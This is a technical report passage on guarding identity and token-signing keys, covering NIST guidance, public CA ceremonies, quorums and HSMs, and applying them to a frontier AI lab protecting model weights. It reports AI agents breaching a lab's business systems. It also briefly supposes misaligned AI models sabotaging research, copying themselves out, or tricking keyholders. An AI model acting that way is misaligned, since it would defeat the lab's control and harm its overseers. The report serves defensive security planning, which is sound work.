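In OpenSSH, an engineer creates the CA key for server logins with the same command that creates an ordinary login key. By default the command saves the key to a file, and a passphrase is optional. That file can end up on an engineer's laptop, where auditors are unlikely to find it and the company's key inventory is unlikely to list it, even though anyone who has it may be able to log in to all of the company's servers.

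None of these products includes an outside check on how the customer uses it. Amazon's auditors examine Amazon's HSMs and staff, but they do not check whether a customer has given 40 engineers permission to sign with its root key.

### What official guidance asks for

Among authorities with widely known guidance, the US government has published the most on token-signing keys, and little of it resembles the rules for public CAs. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, is NIST's general standard for federated sign-ins, in which one organisation vouches for a user to another. Detailed advice on keeping the keys came later, in the guidance on token forgery that NIST finalised with CISA in September 2026.

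That guidance expands on a control that NIST added to its catalogue of federal security controls in November 2023, after the Microsoft theft. The control on keys is a single sentence, which requires organisations to generate and manage the keys that protect access tokens, and to guard those keys against disclosure and misuse, without specifying how.

The guidance sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a breach would do. The final version differs noticeably from the December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid. The right-hand column is based on Mascellino's account of the final text.

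| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use of a signing key | 30 days if a cloud provider's customers share it, 3 months if one customer has its own, 1 year on a company's own servers | 90 days for high-impact systems, 1 year for others |
| Storage at moderate impact and above | An HSM, a secure processor on the server, or confidential computing | Hardware-backed or isolated storage, never persistently on the machines that use the key |
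| Extra rule at high impact | An HSM | Signing inside an isolated execution environment |

The final version appears to give high-impact systems more choice of hardware, and it no longer singles out keys that many customers share. The second change looks like a step backwards, since sharing made the 2023 key theft so damaging. However, the final text requires keys to have the narrowest sensible scope, and a key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment must not sign tokens inside one, which is aimed at the same mistake. Google, Microsoft, Okta and Amazon were among the companies that contributed through a CISA programme, and CISA received nearly 250 public comments.

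The draft requires organisations to generate the keys in modules validated under FIPS 140, but it sets no minimum level for key generation, and a software library can hold a FIPS certificate. The public CA rules require Level 3 or its equivalent for every CA key.

The draft is much weaker on quorums than the public rules. It recommends dual or multi-person control when people distribute keys by hand, particularly for valuable or long-lived keys. Its preferred method is automation, which makes sense for keys that change every month, though a company then needs to control who can change the automation. Organisations must also document who may receive backup copies and review that list regularly, but the list could contain only one person.

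The draft's section on protecting keys recommends that an identity provider, where feasible, sign the file in which it publishes its public keys, using a trusted chain or an external signature. Public CAs would recognise this idea, though most ordinary applications would not check the signature. The section does not call for a scripted ceremony, a witness or an auditor's report.

A default AD FS server would not meet the final guidance at moderate impact because it keeps its key on the machines that use it. Its yearly key replacement would be acceptable at moderate impact but too slow at high impact. The default SAML certificates of all three hosted providers would last too long at any impact level unless customers replaced them early.

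Conformance is voluntary unless a contract or government policy requires it. Galluzzo told Pogorelec that anyone who uses tokens to manage access can draw on the guidance, "whether they are in government or commercial industry". Nobody will check whether private companies that adopt it voluntarily conform to it.

### Public practice and corporate practice compared

Hardly any data exist on what companies typically do. Vendors document what their products allow and sometimes their defaults, but there seems to be no reliable survey of how many AD FS servers use an HSM, how many companies have enabled approval for Entra's administrator roles, or how many internal roots began with a witnessed ceremony. HSM makers have sponsored surveys of people who run internal CAs, but those people are likely to be more careful than average, while breach reports are biased toward companies that are less careful.

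In the table, "required" means the product or a binding rule leaves the owner no choice. "Common" means it is the default or a vendor describes it as usual practice, which is weaker evidence than a count. "Optional" means the owner can arrange it. "Absent" means neither the product nor the provider's public description includes it.

| Public CA practice | Self-run identity server | Hosted provider | Internal CA |
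|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, witnessed key generation | Absent: AD FS generates its own key during setup | Absent: Microsoft describes automatic generation and no witnesses | Optional: nothing in AD CS or Vault calls for it |
| Several people needed to activate a key | Optional: Entrust supports a card quorum for AD FS | Absent from Microsoft's account of Entra's keys | Common in Vault, whose default is 3 of 5 at start-up; optional elsewhere |
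| Two people needed to back up or restore a key | Absent by default: one AD FS administrator can do it | Optional for Azure's HSM customers to set above the minimum of two; unknown for Entra's own keys | Absent by default in AD CS; optional with an HSM |
| Validated hardware | Optional: Microsoft recommends it | Common: Microsoft uses it for access token keys | Required in AWS Private CA, which offers nothing else; optional in AD CS and Vault |
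| Offline root | Absent: the default certificate is self-signed | Absent: ordinary applications trust the signing key directly | Common: Microsoft reports that many organisations keep the root offline |
| Record of key generation and use | Optional: administrators must enable the auditing | Common, but customers' own logs last from 7 days to 6 months by default | Common for issued certificates; optional for detailed auditing in AD CS |
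| Yearly outside audit | Absent | Common: SOC 2 reports, mostly confidential | Optional: CertiPath buys a WebTrust audit |
| Outsider who can force a key out of use | Absent | Absent for private customers, who can only leave | Absent |

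## Which practices a frontier AI lab should adopt, key by key

A frontier AI lab's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. The lab's sign-on system controls who can open the storage that holds the weights, so its identity roots need stronger protection than most companies give theirs. Public CA practices suit some of these keys very well and others hardly at all.

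### What a forged identity could reach

An intruder with a lab's token-signing key could pose as a researcher and copy the model weights, or pose as an engineer who runs training jobs and change the data or code used to train the next model. Tampering could do more harm than theft, because the lab might release the altered model to millions of people before anyone noticed.

Labs commonly require a second employee to approve the most sensitive actions, but if both employees sign in through the same identity provider, an intruder who has its token-signing key can satisfy this rule alone. For example, the intruder can request a copy of some weights as a researcher and approve the request as a colleague, and the log will attribute the two steps to different people.

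A better approval tool would have each of the two approvers sign the request itself, using a private key inside their own hardware security key. The tool would check both signatures against a list of public keys that the identity provider's administrators cannot edit. An intruder would then need both physical devices or a way to change the list. Malware on an approver's laptop could still display one request and submit another for signing, so approvers of weight transfers should use a separate, locked-down device. The list of approvers' keys becomes as important as any identity root, and it changes rarely enough that each change could be made in a ceremony.

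### What labs and the security levels require

Labs' public documents describe approvals in more detail than the keys those approvals depend on. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it used Microsoft's Entra ID to manage identities and required multi-party approval for access to storage containing weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Neither describes a key ceremony or explains who can change the keys used to verify the approvers' identities. Both are short summaries, and the labs may well have controls they don't mention.

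*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the best-known security levels for model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies. The table lists the measures relevant to identity keys and approvals.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, multifactor authentication, commercial identity tools |
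| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions; encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorisation; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No alternative way to recover keys; eight independent layers |

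The overview of the first three levels has no measure specific to the key behind single sign-on, though RAND leaves the details of each measure to an appendix. RAND does cover the danger in its list of attacks, warning that an attacker who compromises a "credentials authority" can generate false credentials and undermine the wider authentication system. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets someone in operations or the legal department bypass the normal controls in an emergency. Such access often reaches the most sensitive data, and some of the people who have it know little about security.

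A lab that counts its security layers should also check which key each one relies on. If the network gateway, the storage system and the approval tool all accept tokens signed with the same key, an attacker who steals that key gets past all three.

The SL5 ban on recovering keys makes sense for a key that encrypts one copy of the weights, because the lab can lose that copy and still have another. If the lab applied the same ban to its internal root, one hardware failure could force it to install a new root on every machine. The lab should therefore back up the root and require a quorum to restore it.

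*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest security level. It would require two authorised people for privileged actions, especially those involving the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. Labs can enforce this through split knowledge or an approval workflow. The workflow is the weaker choice if everyone in it is authenticated by tokens signed with the same key.

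The draft specifies FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. It has no specific requirement for identity providers or token-signing keys, though it covers only measures that take years to prepare and relies on existing government baselines for much of the rest.

The draft would still change how a lab handles sign-on, because it puts the weights on a network with no outside connections. A hosted identity provider cannot sign anyone in to such a network, so the lab would have to run its own identity provider inside the network and protect the token-signing key itself. The draft also allows only signed code to run beside the weights. Someone who stole the code-signing key could get malicious software accepted there, so that key needs equally strong protection.

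*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024 guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends encrypting weights and storing the encryption keys in an HSM. This protects the weights from someone who steals a disk but not from an intruder with a forged identity, because the storage system decrypts the weights for anyone it accepts as an authorised user.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

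In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reportedly entered through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

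AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off the access the same day. There is no sign that the researchers obtained signing keys.

DigiNotar's intruder needed nine days to get from the CA servers' part of the network to the first false certificate, but AI agents work fast enough that a lab should not count on having that long to react. Keeping a card in a safe still protects against such an intruder because software cannot open the safe. An AI system could try to trick a keyholder into opening it, which is one more reason to require several people.

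### Sorting the keys

Who holds a key determines whether the lab can choose its safeguards. Those safeguards can include having people supervise each use only if the key signs infrequently enough.

| Held by | Use | Keys and credentials | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | A few times a year | Internal CA root, HSM administration cards, HSM backups, emergency recovery credentials | Full ceremony, offline storage and a quorum for every use |
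| The lab | All day | Token-signing key of a self-run identity provider; issuing keys for staff, devices, workloads and server logins | Hardware or isolated signing, with a quorum for set-up and policy changes |
| A vendor | All day | Token-signing key and SAML certificates of a hosted identity provider | Contract terms, tight control of administrator accounts and a second credential that the lab issues |

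### Keys that deserve a full ceremony

A full ceremony is worthwhile for a key that will last for years and signs so rarely that people can attend each time. It matters most when nobody could tell later whether someone copied the key at its creation. All of this applies to an internal root, and to HSM backups and administration cards, since a thief who gets enough of either may be able to reach every key inside the HSMs. Emergency credentials also warrant a ceremony, because someone can photograph a recovery code on the day the lab creates it and use it years later.

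A lab has good reason not to start with key ceremonies. The SolarWinds attackers and DigiNotar's intruder used keys that signed every day, and no ceremony would have stopped them. A lab that keeps its token-signing key in a file should move that key into hardware before it buys a safe for its root key.

The objection does not justify skipping ceremonies altogether. The SolarWinds attackers reached the signing key through administrator accounts, and a ceremony would protect the credentials for the emergency versions of those accounts. After a break-in, the lab also needs at least one key it can still trust to certify replacements for the others. An offline root with a complete paper register can serve that purpose, much as the vaulted smartcard at DigiNotar let investigators clear one set of keys.

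Emergency logins need a shorter ceremony than a root key. Most cloud services accept a single login and cannot enforce a quorum on it, so the lab has to create one physically. Two people set up the account and register a hardware security key, and a third person sets the PIN. The first two then seal the key in a numbered bag and put it in a safe that neither can open alone. Using the account then requires both the bag and the PIN, and a broken seal shows that someone has tried to use it.

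### Token signers

An HSM makes the token-signing key hard to copy. Isolated signing makes the key harder to misuse, because the HSM accepts requests only from approved software in a confidential virtual machine. A lab should use both for the signer that controls access to its weights. For ordinary office applications, either one would be a large improvement over keeping the key in a file.

No quorum can approve every token, so the lab has to find the decisions about the signer that happen rarely enough for people to review:

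- creating a key or copying it to another HSM
- permitting another server to request signatures
- approving new signing software
- lengthening the life of a token
- changing the file in which the identity provider publishes its keys

New software is the hardest of these to review, because an approver sees only a hash. Two reviewers can each build the software from the source code on separate machines and check that their hashes match. They still have to read the code, but this check prevents a compromised build server from substituting a different program.

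Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, as insider threats. A lab's own AI agents may write much of its signing software. People should therefore approve each change to that software, and no agent should have access to a keyholder's card or PIN.

A quorum on policy changes works only if the signing system enforces it. If one cloud administrator can replace the whole virtual machine, edit the HSM's access rules or point applications at a different key file, that administrator can bypass the three keyholders. The lab should have someone try each of these routes before it relies on the quorum.

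### Keys that a vendor holds

A lab that uses a vendor's hosted identity provider cannot run a key ceremony for the token-signing key, but it can ask the vendor how it protects the key and write some of the answers into the contract.

| Demand | Reason |
|---|---|
| State where the private keys for access tokens and SAML certificates are | The vendor may keep one kind in an HSM and the other in software |
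| State how many employees must approve a change to the signing software | One person with that power could forge any sign-in |
| Provide an audit report with a control specifically for token-signing keys | A general security report may leave them out |
| Give notice within 24 hours of a suspected key theft | The lab can then cut off its most sensitive systems |
| Supply complete administrator logs to a system that the lab controls | The vendor may delete its own copy within weeks |

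Even a large lab is unlikely to change how a provider with millions of customers runs its signing service, but it can realistically demand notice, logs and direct answers. Microsoft's repairs since 2023 suggest that providers improve their key handling mostly after a major failure and on their own schedule.

The lab, rather than its identity vendor, should make the final decision on who can access its weights. A gateway in front of the weight storage can require the vendor's token, a device certificate from the lab's own CA, and a fresh signature from the employee's hardware security key. Someone who stole the vendor's token-signing key could forge the token but would still lack the certificate and the signature.

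This works only if the lab also controls how employees register a new hardware security key. If employees can register one after an ordinary sign-in, the thief can forge that sign-in and register their own. People with access to model weights should register keys in person, with a colleague who knows them.

### Emergencies and urgent fixes

Requiring a quorum can delay an urgent repair. The lab can avoid much of this problem by requiring fewer people to disable a key than to activate one. For example, one on-call engineer could make applications reject a token-signing key, while three keyholders would have to approve its replacement. A malicious engineer could then lock everyone out, but the lab could undo that within hours, unlike a theft of its weights.

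The number of keyholders also matters more for online systems, because an emergency may require them at night. With the invented risks used earlier, moving from 3 of 5 to 3 of 7 cuts the chance of a lockout from 0.86% to about 0.02% and raises the chance of misuse from 0.12% to 0.38%. That is probably a good trade for the cards that administer online HSMs, but not for a root key that can stay offline until the next working day.

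The lab can also have the root key certify two token-signing keys at each ceremony, with one left inactive as a spare. If the active key is stolen, the keyholders can switch to the spare without using the root key. They should still find out how the thief got the first key, since the same method may work on the spare.

A lab should require a validation certificate when it buys an HSM. Validated firmware can lag behind security fixes, though, so the lab should install urgent fixes without waiting for the updated firmware to be validated. A government contract could forbid running unvalidated firmware, so the lab should settle in advance who can grant an exception.

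Firmware fixes are less urgent for an offline root because nobody can reach it over a network. The keyholders can test the new firmware on the backup device and install it at the next ceremony. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices from two suppliers at each link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the traffic. A lab could similarly buy the root's HSMs from one maker and the token signer's from another. Its staff would have to learn two products, which seems acceptable for a large lab but excessive for a small one.

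### Whom an outside witness protects

Public CAs have outsiders witness their key ceremonies because millions of people outside the company depend on their certificates. A lab's identity roots authenticate its own staff to its own systems, so an outside witness doesn't protect any outside relying party. One could conclude that an employee would do just as well as the witness.

A lab should have an outside witness at its key ceremonies because it can't rule out its own people as a threat. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 must stop, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies can vet employees only to a limited degree. The keyholders, the internal witness and the head of security may all report to the same executive. If that executive orders an unscheduled signature, each of them risks their job by refusing. An outside witness risks much less, and the employees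 know that someone outside the lab will ask about the extra signature in the log.

People outside the lab also rely on its word, even though their browsers never see its certificates. Several labs have published policies that commit them to stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Directors rely partly on these commitments when they approve spending, as do customers when they sign contracts and officials when they decide whether to intervene, but none of them can inspect the safes that hold the lab's keys. The SL5 draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A signed statement from someone the chief does not employ is better evidence.

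An outside witness can confirm that several people followed a script to create a key and locked it away, but cannot rule out later misuse of a token-signing key. A lab should therefore not present a ceremony report as proof that its sign-on system is secure. The witness also learns where the safes are, and the lab can limit that risk by providing an escort and not giving the witness a card or PIN.

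An outsider should attend when the lab creates its root and return once a year to count the cards and compare the registers with the door records. Internal auditors can witness the other ceremonies.

### A precedent in driving licences

The US government has already applied public CA practices to issuers unrelated to browsers. Some states offer driving licences that people carry on their phones. A state's root key certifies the keys that sign these licences, so a thief who had it could create a false licence in any name. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which checks identities at airports, set conditions for accepting these licences in a rule that the Federal Register (2024) published on 25 October. According to State of Utah's *Annex F*, the rule took effect on 25 November 2024 and applies to states that seek federal acceptance through a waiver.

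The rule's technical appendix cites the CA/Browser Forum's requirements throughout, including section 6.1.1.1 on key generation. The appendix requires a script, multi-person control, split knowledge and an HSM at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or 4 for the root. It differs from the public standard in several places.

| Subject | Public website CAs | State licence issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Witness when creating a root | A qualified auditor, or a video and an auditor's report | A qualified person in a trusted role who takes no other part, or a video |
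| Ceremony for keys that sign every day | Recommended if the root's operator runs them | Required |
| Network connection of the root | Separate physical network | Offline or air-gapped |
| Ending a departing employee's access | Within 24 hours | Within 4 hours for privileged access |

The offline rule closely follows a sentence that the Forum removed from its network requirements in 2024, so states must still meet a condition that public CAs no longer face. The rule also refers to a fixed edition of the Baseline Requirements. NIST's register of standards cited in regulations lists version 1.8.6, from December 2022, while the Forum has reached version 2.3.2. A lab that adopts the public standard should also name a version, so that outsiders cannot suddenly change its obligations, and review that choice every year.

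The precedent shows that a regulator considered these practices suitable for organisations that are not commercial CAs. It also shows that a ceremony can be small, since the rule lets a state create its root with as few as two people, an administrator and a witness. It is weaker evidence that a lab would follow such rules voluntarily. States have a reason to comply because TSA officers can refuse their licences, but a lab running an internal CA does not have that reason.

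### A plan for a lab of 3,000 people

Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, of whom 800 work on a research network that holds the model weights. It has two sites far enough apart that one fire or flood would not hit both. It rents an identity provider for 300 office applications and runs its own for the research network. Every figure in this plan is an assumption or follows from one, including the earlier estimate of 40 tokens per person per working day.

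| Key or credential | Place | People who must act | Uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal root | Offline HSM in a safe at the main site, with a backup HSM at the second | 3 of 5 for every use | 28 signatures |
| Administration cards for online HSMs | Individual lockboxes, four at the main site and three at the second | 3 of 7 | 30 policy changes |
| Emergency logins for the hosted identity provider and cloud accounts | A safe at each site, with PINs held elsewhere | One person to open the safe with a colleague, and another with the PIN | 4 tests |
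| Research token-signing key | HSMs at both sites that accept requests only from approved software | 3 of 7 for set-up and policy changes | 8 million signatures for staff, plus those for programs |
| Issuing keys for staff and devices | Online HSMs | 3 of 7 for set-up and policy changes | 78,000 certificates, if 6,500 people and devices each get one a month |
| Workload CA above the daily signing keys | Online HSM | 3 of 7 for set-up and policy changes | 365 certificates |
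| Key for server logins | Online HSM | 3 of 7 for set-up and policy changes | 200,000 certificates, if 800 people get one each working day |
| Token-signing key for office applications | The vendor's systems | The vendor's staff | 30 million signatures |

The root signs seven items at each quarterly ceremony: certificates for the three subordinate CAs, certificates for two research token-signing keys, a revocation list and the list of people who may approve access to weights. The research gateway is the lab's own software, so the lab can make it check the root's signature on each token-signing key. Ordinary applications would ignore that signature. With two token-signing keys per quarter, each is used for about 46 days, within NIST's 90-day limit for high-impact systems.

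New approvers have to wait for the next ceremony, but a single administrator can suspend an approver at any time. The five root keyholders are different people from the seven who administer the online HSMs. Each root keyholder has one card at each site, because a fire that destroyed three of five cards would otherwise make the backup HSM useless.

The lab has to pay for all of this every year. The estimates below value staff time at $200 an hour.

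| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six HSMs | $25,000 each over five years, plus 20% a year for support | $60,000 |
| Rooms, safes and cameras | $200,000 over ten years | $20,000 |
| Root ceremonies | Four, at 80 hours each including preparation | $64,000 |
| Reviews of policy changes | 30, at six hours each | $36,000 |
| Drills and tests | 160 hours | $32,000 |
| Outside witness and yearly examination | Fees | $120,000 |
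| Engineers who run the signers | Three full-time | $1,200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,532,000** |

That comes to about $510 per employee. The engineers account for 78% of the total and the ceremonies for only 4%, so a lab would save little by skipping the ceremonies. The lab may already employ some of those engineers, which would lower the additional cost.

Recovery times depend on practice, so the lab should treat these as targets until it has met them in a drill.

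| Event | Time to stop the harm | Time to restore normal service |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies or misuses the research token-signing key | 5 minutes, for one engineer to make the gateway reject it | 2 hours, for three keyholders to activate the spare |
| The vendor reports a stolen key | 15 minutes, to cut off the most sensitive office applications | Depends on the vendor |
| A thief copies an issuing key | 4 hours, to make managed machines reject its certificates | 3 days, including an emergency root ceremony |
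| The root's HSM fails | No immediate harm | 1 day, using the backup |
| A thief copies the root key | 1 day for the most sensitive systems | 2 weeks, to install a new root everywhere |

Disabling a key in five minutes may still be too slow to stop the theft of model weights. RAND noted in 2024 that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, an attacker can copy out a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so a team that needs ten minutes to notice the theft and five to disable the key will be too late. If hardware limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same theft takes 22 hours. The lab needs that limit as well as the key controls, and RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4.

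The lab cannot build all this at once. In the first month it can copy the administrator logs to a separate system, cut the number of people who can change the identity provider, and create the sealed emergency logins. Moving the research token-signing key into hardware and building the gateway might take six months. The first root ceremony can follow. If the existing root is on a networked server that signs a few times a year, someone can disconnect that server and switch it off in an afternoon, before the ceremony takes place.
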